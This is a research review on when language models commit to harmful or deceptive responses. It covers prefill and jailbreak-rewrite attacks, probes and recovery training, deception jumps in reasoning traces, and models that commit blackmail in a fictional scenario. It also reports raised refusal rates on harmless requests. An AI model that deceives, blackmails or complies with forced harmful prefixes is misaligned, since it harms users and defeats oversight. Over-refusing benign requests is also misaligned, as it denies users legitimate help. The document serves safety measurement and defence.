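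The near-perfect scores may be somewhat inflated. The harmful training answers and the test prefixes came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless answers came from elsewhere, so the probe could partly be detecting a writing style. Style alone can't explain why the header worked better than the last token, because both probes were given the same texts. The probe also worked on harmful answers that the tested models wrote themselves. It cut the success rate of four prompt-based jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%. But the probe learned to detect harmful text, which is not the same as a high q, because a response can contain harmful text and still be about to stop.

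Yang, Zhao and Li tested both versions on newer models and confirmed that the header restores refusals. With the first version, harm rates after 500 forced tokens were at most 3.1% on Gemma 4 and zero on Qwen3.5. But Yang and colleagues found many more false alarms than Zhang and colleagues, who had reported that on Gemma 2 9B the first version wrongly stopped 6.2% of XSTest's harmless requests and the probe stopped 0.4%.

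| Harmless XSTest requests refused | Ordinary model | Header, then continue | Header, then probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% |

Zhang and colleagues counted only refusals triggered by their checks, while the later test counted every refusal. This difference accounts for at most the 6 to 12 points in the first column. Part of the apparent recovery on these newer models occurs because they are more willing to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

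### The same prefix under another policy

After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused when it simply continued, but it refused about nine times in ten on AdvBench once the header was added back. Only the continuation policy had changed so, as in the earlier temperature example, the same prefix can be past the point of no return under one policy and not under another.

In the earlier letter to Sam, q was 0.96 after "here is the letter." under ordinary sampling. If a safeguard inserted the header at that point and got a refusal nine times in ten, and the response otherwise continued as before, q would fall to 0.10 × 0.96, or about 0.10. Once the threat is on the user's screen, changing the policy can prevent only further harm.

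Bach and colleagues' altered decoding rule, which stopped nearly all prefill attacks, is another example, and Yang, Zhao and Li give a stricter one. Their method, J-Anchor, measures signals of refusal and harmfulness in the hidden states at the header, before any forced text, then adjusts later hidden states wherever the refusal signal has faded. In one variant, on Qwen3.5 4B, the adjustments began only after the prefill had ended, so the model processed all 500 harmful tokens without adjustment. The harm rate on StrongREJECT was 4.8%, compared with 91.7% without the method. Reading the harmful text had not destroyed the model's ability to refuse, which fits the finding in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) that a prefilled model still represents the request as harmful.

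But a fall in harm doesn't always mean that refusal has returned. On Gemma 4, adjusting the hidden states in random directions reduced harm to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. The disturbance alone may have been enough to disrupt the harmful answer. On Qwen3.5, random adjustments left 59.1% of the continuations harmful, so the direction mattered there.

### What an average curve can't show

A smooth curve of H(k) doesn't show that responses commit gradually. For example, q could jump from 0.02 to 0.98 at a single token for each of four prompts, but at a different place each time.

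| Tokens forced | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The average rises steadily even though each prompt has one sharp commitment jump. Four prompts that each rose gradually through 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74 would give the same last column. The average of 0.50 at ten tokens suggests a transition prefix, but none of the four prompts is close to one at that length.

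Sampling each prompt repeatedly would separate the two cases. With 20 rollouts per prompt at ten tokens, the jumping prompts would give counts near 0 or 20, and the gradual ones would give about 10 each. Published averages provide only weak evidence. If all 330 prompts in Qi and colleagues' test had the same q of 0.57, the average would vary by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, but it wouldn't vary at all if every prompt had a q of 0 or 1. The reported standard deviations over three runs were 0.9, 1.6, 2.5 and 0.4 points at the four prefill lengths. These figures suggest a mixture of prompts that nearly always recover and prompts that rarely do, but three runs are too few to be sure.

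Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would count a model that turned back later as one that never did. If a model had a 0.5% chance of breaking off at each token, it would do so within 50 tokens 22% of the time and within 500 tokens 92% of the time. Keyword checks also miss responses that drift into something harmless without refusing, and they can count a response as turning back even when harmful text follows the refusal phrase.

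Yang, Zhao and Li found harm rates of 83 to 94% after 500 forced tokens, using a classifier and a much longer window, so the collapse of recovery isn't an artefact of keyword checks. But their classifier gives one label to the whole continuation. Neither study can distinguish a model that never stops from one that stops after another paragraph of harm. The difference may not matter much to a user who has already read that paragraph, but it matters for estimating how q changes along the response.

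### Prefixes the models would write themselves

For a fixed continuation policy, q after a given prefix does not depend on whether the model or an attacker wrote the prefix. Forced and ordinary generation differ only in which prefixes occur.

That difference can be enormous. If a forced opening leads to harm 90% of the time but the model would write it only once in a million responses, it adds less than one in a million to the risk at the prompt. Zhou and Wang saw a mild form of this with first tokens, where average risk fell sharply once they weighted each opening by its probability. The difference should be larger for a prefix of hundreds of tokens written by another model. The prefixes in these tests were fixed phrases or came from jailbroken GPT models. A model that starts complying on its own may write something more hesitant and recover from it more easily. But it may also start complying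 mainly on prompts whose harm it doesn't recognise, where recovery would be rarer. Prefill curves alone don't show which effect is larger.

Experiments on recovery training suggest that the gap matters in practice. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. During training, a streaming monitor marked the first unsafe token in the model's reasoning, and a program cut the text there and stored the prefix. The model later practised continuing from that prefix and was rewarded for a safe final answer. The store discarded its oldest prefixes as it filled up, so the examples reflected the model's recent mistakes.

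They compared this with plain reinforcement learning and with RECAP, which uses unsafe prefixes prepared in advance. All three methods used the same 3,000 prompts. The table shows the share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model | Before training | No unsafe prefixes | Prepared prefixes | The model's own prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
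| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

For Qwen3 8B, training on prepared prefixes was slightly worse than using none, while training on prefixes it had generated itself raised safety by 12 points. The most likely explanation is that the unsafe states this model reaches by itself differ from those in the prepared prefixes. However, *Self-ReSET* also prioritises stored prefixes over ordinary prompts, so the amount of training on prefixes may differ as well as their content.

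The models trained on their own prefixes also recovered fairly steadily when the researchers forced unsafe reasoning of different lengths on them, provided the models had generated that reasoning themselves. Recovering from another model's reasoning was much harder. On passages from DeepSeek-R1 in which the harmful purpose emerged gradually, the untrained versions of the two DeepSeek-distilled models never recovered. After training, the Qwen-based model recovered 23.5% of the time and the Llama-based one 37%.

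## Where do models commit when no opening is forced on them?

Prefill tests start from text that a model might never write by itself, and the source of that text can affect what the model does next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into reasoning that had led models to commit blackmail in a fictional office. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models committed blackmail. Similar sentences that the models themselves wrote at the same point had a far larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

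To find where a model commits unaided, researchers sample completions from prefixes that the model wrote itself. They have done this for the first few tokens of direct answers and, sentence by sentence, for models that reason before acting. Zhou and Wang call the measured quantity branch risk, Merrill and Srivastava call it the counterfactual deception rate, and *ProbGuard* (2026) calls it safety risk. Each is a version of q, the probability that a completion from a given prefix ends badly, estimated from sampled endings.

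### Risk after the first token

Zhou and Wang's branch risk is q after one token. They measured it on 100 harmful requests and three models, with 100 rollouts for each of the 100 most likely first tokens. Weighting the results by each token's probability corrects for forcing the first token. Their judge counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even a vague or mistaken one, so a judge with a stricter standard for harm would give lower risks.

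They then selected the requests for which the most likely first token led to no harmful rollouts. For many of these requests, another first token was high-risk, meaning at least half of its rollouts were harmful.

| Model | Requests with no harm after the likeliest first token | Of these, requests with a high-risk alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 34 (53.1%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94 | 64 (68.1%) |
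| Qwen 3.8 27B | 87 | 30 (34.5%) |

A high-risk alternative first token adds little to q at the prompt if the model almost never chooses it. On Gemma 4, the average risk was 0.0351 after the most likely first token and 0.0354 after a first token sampled with the usual probabilities. Sampling the first token made almost no difference on average, probably because the model nearly always opens with its most likely token. Of the 100 requests, 94 had no harmful rollouts after the most likely token, so the other six must account for nearly all of the 0.0351, which puts their average risk near 0.6.

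The risky alternatives matter mainly when a higher temperature or a prefill brings them into play.

### When the prompt has already settled the outcome

Zhou and Wang also tested whether a safer first token could prevent a harmful response. They subtracted 32 times each token's estimated risk from its raw score, drew the first token from the altered scores, and let the model write the rest as usual. At their temperature of 0.8, raising a token's estimated risk by 0.5 makes it about 500 million times less likely relative to the others, so this "rerouting" strongly favours the safest tokens. Estimating the risks takes 1,600 rollouts per prompt, and they present rerouting as a diagnostic rather than a practical defence.

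For the plain requests to Gemma 4, rerouting cut the average risk from 0.035 to 0.011. Rerouting was also applied to nine rewrites of each request, which used standard techniques for getting past refusals. The table gives the average risk before and after rerouting. The last column gives the share of first tokens that were high-risk under the riskiest rewrite of each request.

| Model | All nine rewrites | Riskiest rewrite of each request | High-risk first tokens |
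|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.468 → 0.234 | 0.977 → 0.885 | 92.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.234 → 0.119 | 0.884 → 0.647 | 87.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.079 → 0.010 | 0.439 → 0.058 | 40.2% |

Rerouting reduced the risk of the riskiest rewrites by 86.9% on Qwen 3.8 but only 9.3% on Gemma 3. The researchers chose the riskiest rewrite again after rerouting, so these figures reflect what an attacker with all nine rewrites could still achieve. The effect on a single prompt can be much larger. When the researchers instead kept the rewrite that had the highest estimated risk before rerouting, Gemma 3's risk fell from 0.97 to 0.57.

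With Gemma 3's riskiest rewrites, q averaged 0.98 before the model had written anything, so more than half of the requests must have had a q above 0.95 at the prompt. Under ordinary sampling, those responses passed the point of no return before they began. Across all the requests, the expected squared changes in q during the response add up to at most 0.023 on average, compared with 0.25 for a prompt at even odds, so the response's own tokens had little effect on the outcome.

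A high q at the prompt can also mean that the model prefers a risky opening while safe ones are still available, in which case changing the first token would help. When more than nine in ten first tokens are high-risk, changing the opening usually doesn't help, and the model is committed at the prompt in a stronger sense.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Across all the rewrites, Gemma 3's most likely first token was high-risk in 416 cases. In 159 of these, the same token was among the 100 most likely for the plain request but was not high-risk there. In another 179, it was not among those 100. For Qwen 3.8, the same token went from lower risk after the plain request to high risk after the rewrite in 38 of 67 cases. The same opening token can therefore lead to a refusal after one prompt and to harm after another, so a fixed list of dangerous openings would miss much of the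 risk.

Kapoor and colleagues compute a pruned-tree total, called harmful reachability, that extends the analysis to eight tokens. They also applied 18 rewrites to each request and took the highest value. The averages rose from 0.004 to about 0.91 for the two Qwen2.5 models, from 0.211 to 0.78 for Mistral and from 0.002 to 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the judge labelled such short openings correctly, the rewritten prompt alone made a harmful opening likely for the Qwen models and Mistral. Mistral was the riskiest model on plain requests but less risky than the Qwen models on rewritten ones. The backward pass also assigns a value to every prefix in the tree, so the same computation could show which of the eight tokens changes the risk, but they report values only for the prompt.

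### Following deception through a reasoning trace

Merrill and Srivastava looked beyond the opening of the completion by studying four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone is advantageous, but no prompt instructs the model to deceive. Each model reasons in writing and then takes an action, and the rules below determine whether that action counts as deceptive.

| Situation | What counts as deceptive | Deceptive traces with a jump, range over the four models |
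|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Playing a card that doesn't match the claimed rank | 26.1–44.4% |
| Maze Guide | Recommending a move off the shortest path | 17.2–81.8% |
| Investment Advisor | Recommending the worst product, which pays the highest commission | 2.2–64.5% |
| Car Sales | Concealing a known defect | 14.5–78.3% |
| Offer Negotiation | Falsely claiming a better job offer | 2.0–57.9% |

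The study sampled several traces from each starting position and, if both outcomes occurred, kept one honest trace and one deceptive one. This gave 100,000 traces. It also excluded starting positions from which every sampled trace had the same outcome, which are the clearest cases of commitment in the prompt.

Instead of estimating q after every sentence, they searched adaptively.

1. A binary search looks for the earliest sentence after which more than half of 50 rollouts are deceptive.
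2. The program finds the two neighbouring measured prefixes with the largest rise between them and measures a prefix midway between the two.
3. It repeats the second step for eight rounds.

The search measured an average of 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, in traces that averaged 43 to 70 sentences. Even so, it took about six weeks on 24 GPUs and generated 91.5 billion tokens. The search could still miss a large rise in a stretch it never refined, particularly if a fall soon followed.

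A rise above the threshold of 0.3 counted as a deceptive commitment jump, and an equally large fall counted as an honest one. Positions show how far through the reasoning the first jump came, as a percentage, averaged over the traces that had a jump.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump | Average position | Honest traces with a jump | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
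| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The deceptive jumps are usually described as late, and their average positions of 57 to 67% are only somewhat later than the 50% expected if jumps were scattered at random. An honest ending can still be more likely after a jump, so a jump is not a point of no return, despite the paper's title.

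Two other problems make the study's positions harder to interpret. In Maze Guide, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so some jumps there may be navigation mistakes. The paper also gives the sampling temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0.5 in another, and q depends on this temperature.

To check whether people could recognise the jumps, Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers short excerpts from traces that ended in deception. When the excerpt stopped just before the jump, the majority of workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When it included the jump, the majority predicted deception in 78.7%. In a second task, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. About a third of their answers were "no clear decision yet". When a majority chose a sentence, it was the detected jump 96.8% of the time. Individual workers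 who chose a sentence agreed less often, between 63 and 88% depending on the model.

In these traces, the model tends to state its decision in the sentence that makes deception much more likely. In other tasks, the statement can come later. Macar and colleagues studied a model deciding whether to interview a job candidate and found that almost every response containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the sentence itself had a tiny effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

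### Predicting and weakening the jump

Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to tell whether a sentence had caused a deceptive jump. They used four situations for training and the fifth for testing, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning the vocabulary of one situation. Classifiers based on word frequencies performed near chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 (0.5 is chance). Those based on the hidden state at the end of the sentence reached 0.65 to 0.71.

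Measures of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, gave 0.64 to 0.73. The most useful were how strongly the model attended to the current sentence compared with earlier text, and how far this had shifted from its previous values. Combining attention measures with a compressed hidden state gave 0.70 to 0.755.

These results suggest that jumps in different situations leave a similar but weak internal trace. At 0.755, a classifier ranks an ordinary sentence above a jump about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also label each sentence after processing it, so they detect jumps that have just happened rather than predict them. Detecting jumps also doesn't measure q itself, since q may stay high for thirty sentences after a jump with no further jump to detect.

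To find out which parts of the network cause a jump, they used patching. They took a deceptive sentence that had caused a jump and an honest sentence sampled from the same prefix. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence, but replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the honest one. Then they measured how much the deceptive sentence's average probability per token fell. They chose the heads using Bluff alone and tested them in other situations.

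| Model | Heads replaced | Fall using honest outputs | Fall using unrelated deceptive outputs | Fall using random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. But for GPT-OSS-20B, inserting outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences had nearly as much effect as inserting honest ones, so most of the fall there may come from disrupting the sentence. The two Qwen models provide the best evidence that honest information specifically weakens the deceptive sentence.

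Even a large fall in that probability does not show that q falls, because the model could express the same decision in other words. A steering experiment on R1-Distill Qwen-7B tested directly whether q falls. The researchers computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activity in the Bluff heads. For each situation, they chose ten prefixes that ended just before a jump and already had a high rate of deception. They added the difference to the heads' outputs while the model wrote the next 50 tokens.

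Deception fell in every situation, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%. That starting rate means deception was already the more likely outcome before the sentence that counted as the commitment, though the researchers had picked these prefixes for their high rates. The steering stopped after 50 tokens, and the model could still turn deceptive later, so a longer intervention might have reduced deception further.

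### Do refusals really commit earlier?

In models that answer directly, the opening words do much to determine whether the model refuses or complies. In reasoning models, the deception jumps come on average more than halfway through the reasoning. Part of this contrast comes from where the measurement starts. A model that answers directly can only commit within its answer, while a jump 60% of the way through a reasoning model's reasoning still comes before the first word of the answer.

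Reasoning length alone can't explain the rest. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested two of the models from the deception study on harmful and borderline requests. They chose 32 prompts per model for which the outcome varied widely between reasoning traces but hardly at all once a trace was complete. If every score had been 0 or 1, their cut-off for choosing prompts would have limited q at the prompt to between about 0.25 and 0.75. They then sampled ten rollouts after each sentence of a trace and tracked how much the outcomes still varied.

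For R1-Distill Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. On one request, an opening in which the model took up the question as its own led to almost full compliance, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1. A very similar opening, which noted that someone was asking the question, led to a refusal in all 15 rollouts. That only shows that q was below about 0.22, but the contrast is still large. The same two sentences had similar effects on R1-Distill Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same larger model. No simple rule links the wording to compliance, since another opening in which the model took up the question scored only 0.18.

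In the deception study, the same Llama model's jumps came 58% of the way through on average. The model reasoned in writing both times, so the task seems to matter. Position also varies between the deception tasks, from 48% in Maze Guide to 74% in Offer Negotiation for this model. Jumps may come later in the deception tasks because a harmful request is recognisable at once, whereas choosing a card or a route requires working out the situation first. Refusal training may also teach the model to sort requests in its opening sentence, and it has no comparable training for tasks like selling used cars.

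When commitment happens also depends on the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the variation declined gradually over the reasoning, even on harmful requests. They suggest that the smaller distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's reasoning, may pick up the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B was trained partly through reinforcement learning and explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger than the distilled models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

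Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define commitment. Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked the spread of outcomes, which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, while Merrill and Srivastava located single large changes. A trace could lose half its uncertainty in the first sentence and still have its first jump of 0.3 much later, or never. Thresholds also matter, since *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a higher threshold delays the measured moment of commitment, although that moment still came before the model stated its answer.

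*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, a probe's measure of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and fell in the last few tokens before the answer. This may not show late commitment on harmful requests, because a probe's score can change without a change in sampled outcomes. If the fall happens in nearly every response, it can't be a commitment jump, because q has no expected change from one token to the next. A model that reliably abandons its refusal at the end already has a high q while the probe still indicates refusal. The model refused more often when the researchers cut its reasoning short and moved it straight to its answer, but this changed the continuation policy, so the same prefix could have a lower q.

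### Traces without a jump

Between 42 and 84% of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, had no detected jump above 0.3. Some of them probably started high. A trace that starts with q at 0.8 cannot rise that much unless q falls first, while in an honest trace from the same prompt, q has to fall all the way down. For R1-Distill Llama-8B in Offer Negotiation, only 4.1% of deceptive traces had a jump, compared with 71.0% of honest ones. For R1-Distill Qwen-7B in Maze Guide, 81.8% of deceptive traces had one, compared with 1.6% of honest ones. These figures would fit this explanation if the first model usually lies in its situation and the second is usually honest. In such cases, a missing jump means that the prompt had already produced much of the commitment. Measuring the average q at the prompt in each situation would test this.

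Other traces may commit in several smaller steps. If the probability of deception runs 0.40, 0.65, 0.90, 1.00, the model goes from leaning honest to certain deception in three sentences with no jump above 0.3. About two-thirds of the changes above 0.1 that Merrill and Srivastava measured were below 0.2.

The change can also be spread over the whole trace. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied longer and longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. Across the 40 questions, the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence, because the hint had biased many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider. If a harmful response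 develops this way, there may be no single sentence that committed the model to it, although one can still ask when q passed 0.95.

An idea can also be decisive without producing a jump in probability if the model would have written it anyway. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts per sentence from 20 traces for each of four models. When they resampled from a sentence onwards, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. The models often returned to a missing idea a few sentences later, so the probability of blackmail before the sentence already reflected that idea. When they counted only the rollouts in which the idea never came back, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Sentences about the model's own survival still had almost no effect.

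A gradual rise also needs a control that compares each prefix with a fresh start given the same total number of tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most apparent transitions within reasoning traces are artefacts of the token budget, and that earlier resampling studies, including work on deception, lacked this control. If every rollout may add 1,000 tokens, one that starts 800 tokens in has a total budget of 1,800, while one from the prompt has 1,000. The extra tokens can raise the chance of solving a problem even if the prefix doesn't help. They should matter less for a choice between honesty and deception. They could more easily produce a slow rise over fifty sentences, but they can hardly explain a jump between adjacent sentences, whose budgets differ by only a few words.

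## How can one test whether an internal signal tracks commitment?

Rollouts measure q directly, but they are far too slow to use while a model is writing. A signal in the model's hidden states that tracked q would take almost no extra compute to read, because the model computes those states anyway. The main difficulty is distinguishing such a signal from one that merely differs between harmful and safe responses. Chemists have the same problem when they look for a reaction coordinate, and their tests apply to text with few changes.

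### What a good coordinate has to do

The committor doesn't explain why one arrangement of atoms is more likely to react than another. Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, therefore look for a reaction coordinate, a simple function of a few measurable quantities that approximates the committor. *Folding mechanism of a polymer chain with short-range attractions* (2015) gives the requirement that all arrangements with the same value of the coordinate should have the same committor.

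A variable can distinguish reactants from products without tracking commitment to either. Mori and colleagues review the standard example, a small molecule called alanine dipeptide. Two of its angles, φ and ψ, clearly separate its two stable shapes. But when researchers used those angles to sample arrangements from the apparent top of the barrier, the committors ranged almost evenly from 0 to 1. Adding a third angle, θ, made them cluster around one half. In a later analysis of 90 candidate variables, θ had the most influence near the transition state and φ had the most near the stable shapes. By analogy, the features that best separate finished refusals from finished harmful answers may not be the ones that matter at a transition prefix.

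For text, a candidate coordinate is a number r(s) computed from the hidden states at prefix s, such as a probe's score or a combination of several measurements. Two prefixes with the same r should have the same q, even if their prompts and wording differ.

### Fitting a candidate to rollouts

The likelihood method treats q as a logistic function of the candidate features:

q̂(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(s))), with r(s) = a₀ + a₁f₁(s) + … + aₘfₘ(s).

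The f's are the features and the a's are weights to fit. When r is 0, the predicted q is one half. Suppose kᵢ of the nᵢ rollouts from prefix sᵢ are harmful. The best weights are those that maximise the log-likelihood,

ln L = Σ [kᵢ ln q̂(sᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − q̂(sᵢ))].

If 7 of 10 rollouts from a prefix are harmful, that prefix contributes −6.1 to the score when the prediction is 0.7, −6.9 when it is 0.5 and −9.3 when it is 0.95, so overconfident predictions lower the score the most.

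The method works with very few rollouts per prefix, as long as there are many prefixes. Töpfer and colleagues fitted their model to two trajectories per arrangement. An ordinary response is a rollout from each of its prefixes, so a developer could use existing responses, provided the same continuation policy generated them. But the prefixes of one response share the same outcome, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent rollouts.

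Many linear probes already use this formula, but what they estimate depends on the labels used to train them. A probe trained on the outcomes of sampled continuations estimates q, while one trained to recognise harmful requests estimates whether the request is harmful.

Adding features always improves the fit to the existing data, so Peters and Trout keep a new one only if it raises ln L by at least ½ ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. For 10,000 independent rollouts, that is 4.6. A probe with a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a typical hidden state would need a gain of almost 19,000. The largest possible gain from 10,000 outcomes is 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900, so 10,000 rollouts could never justify the full probe by this rule. Researchers can instead test a few directions chosen in advance, or penalise large weights as Mori and colleagues do. Either way, they should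 check the fit on prompts they didn't use for fitting.

The test also needs enough prefixes with intermediate q. Töpfer and colleagues warn that in a reaction with a high barrier, the committor is close to a step function, so a model can predict most cases well and still reveal little about the mechanism. The same may be true of text. If 95% of prefixes have a q near 0 or 1, a probe that classifies all of those correctly and the rest at chance will be right 97.5% of the time. Töpfer and colleagues therefore sampled about as many arrangements with committors between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. They then checked the fitted model on 442 arrangements from a separate run, with 200 two-way shots each, and found it accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98.

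### The histogram test

A good fit shows that a candidate is right on average. The histogram test checks whether it is right for individual prefixes.

1. Take prefixes from new prompts at which the candidate predicts a q close to one half.
2. Sample N rollouts from each, under the usual continuation policy.
3. Plot the measured values of q.

If the candidate tracks commitment, the values cluster around one half. A wide distribution, or one with several peaks, clearly indicates a poor coordinate, according to *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020).

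Sampling noise widens the histogram even for a perfect candidate. Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2020), in *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*, remove the noise by subtracting its variance. If the histogram has mean μ and standard deviation σ_H, the true spread σ is given by

σ² = [σ_H² − μ(1 − μ)/N] × N/(N − 1).

(They leave out the last factor, which is close to 1.)

Here are invented results for two candidates, each tested on 200 prefixes with 50 rollouts per prefix.

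| Share of rollouts that were harmful | Candidate A: prefixes | Candidate B: prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 92 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 27 | 6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 27 | 6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation without noise | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The noise variance is 0.25/50 = 0.005. Noise therefore accounts for more than half of candidate A's observed variance of 0.0081, leaving a true spread of only 0.06. Candidate A passes, but candidate B fails because nearly all of its prefixes are already committed one way or the other. There is no standard cut-off, but a perfect candidate would have a spread of 0, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would give 0.29, and values split equally between 0 and 1 would give 0.50.

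Candidate B is well calibrated because half of the rollouts from these prefixes end in harm. But it could be a probe that measures only how dangerous the request sounds. In the example of the letter to Sam, q is 0.01 after "I can't" and 0.96 after "Sure, here is the letter." Such a probe gives the same prediction for both prefixes, which can be correct on average but wrong for each one. Published calibration curves therefore can't show that a probe tracks commitment.

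A candidate signal can also fail because it follows only one of several routes to harm. In *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) plot how a single quantity is distributed at each value of the committor during a reaction. In a system with two routes, the distribution split into two bands. A harmful letter to Sam can begin with "Sure," or "I can", so a signal tied to "Sure," would also split into two bands.

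For a point of no return, one should repeat the test at prefixes where the candidate predicts 0.95. If every such prefix has a q of 0.95, the true spread is 0. If one in twenty is certain to end safely and the rest in harm, the mean is the same but the spread is 0.22. In that case, the signal does not capture something that already distinguishes the safe responses.

Each candidate selects different prefixes, so each needs its own histogram. One of Peters and Trout's histograms took 32,000 trajectories. The test of candidate A takes 10,000 rollouts, or about 5 million tokens if a rollout averages 500. It therefore makes sense to screen candidates by likelihood first.

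### Controls for wording and position

A probe may only be picking up words in the text. For example, a high score isn't surprising after the model has written "Sure, here is the letter." To control for this, one can fit a second model to the same rollouts using only the text, and compare the two on new prompts. The model computes its hidden states from the prefix, so they contain no information that the prefix lacks, and a perfect reader of the text could do as well as any probe. The comparison therefore shows whether the probe adds anything to what a particular reader of the text can find. For this reason, the baselines should include a strong one, such as a fine-tuned language model, as well as a simple word count. Merrill and Srivastava's hidden-state and attention features predicted deceptive jumps better than word counts did, but they have not been shown to beat a stronger baseline.

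The effect of position is easier to overlook. In the earlier nine-token example, q rises from 0.10 to 1.00, and its correlation with the number of tokens written is 0.92. Any signal that grows with the length of the response would seem to track commitment just as well. This problem arises when researchers study only harmful responses, because q has to rise on average along them. Researchers can include safe responses in their natural proportion, or compare prefixes of equal length. They can also fit a model with position alone and measure how much adding the signal improves its likelihood.

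### Which tests have researchers run?

No published study appears to have run the histogram test on harmful completions, but three studies of internal signals come close enough to show what is missing.

| Test | *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | *When Does a Language Model Commit?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to outcomes after the same prefix | One outcome for each of 70 requests | No | No |
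| Histogram test | No | No | No |
| Text-only baseline | Only length and keywords of the request | No | No |
| Position control for the signal | No | Partial | Yes |
| Did intervening change the outcome? | Yes | Yes | No |

The header-token probes described earlier, and the probes in deployed monitors, need the same tests.

### A harm reading that stays the same

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), the independent researcher Alex Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Kwon then forced four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to begin their responses with "Sure, here is". Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had refused all the harmful requests, now refused 3% of them.

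The probe's average reading was 0.975 for harmful requests the model complied with, 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests. Because the prefill left so few refusals, the 0.966 figure comes from the harmful requests without the prefill, so the complied and refused groups contain almost the same requests. The probe also reads a hidden state that the model computes before the response begins. The prefill can't affect that state, so the two averages could hardly have differed.

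This is also why the harm reading can't be a reaction coordinate. It stays at about 0.97 while the prefill takes the model from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance. Töpfer and colleagues likewise rejected two candidate angles because the angles took similar values in the reactant, the transition state and the product.

The harm reading could still be part of a better coordinate. With a weaker opening, "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The harm reading predicted which requests the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, while request length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. A probe using the full hidden state reached about 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single direction.

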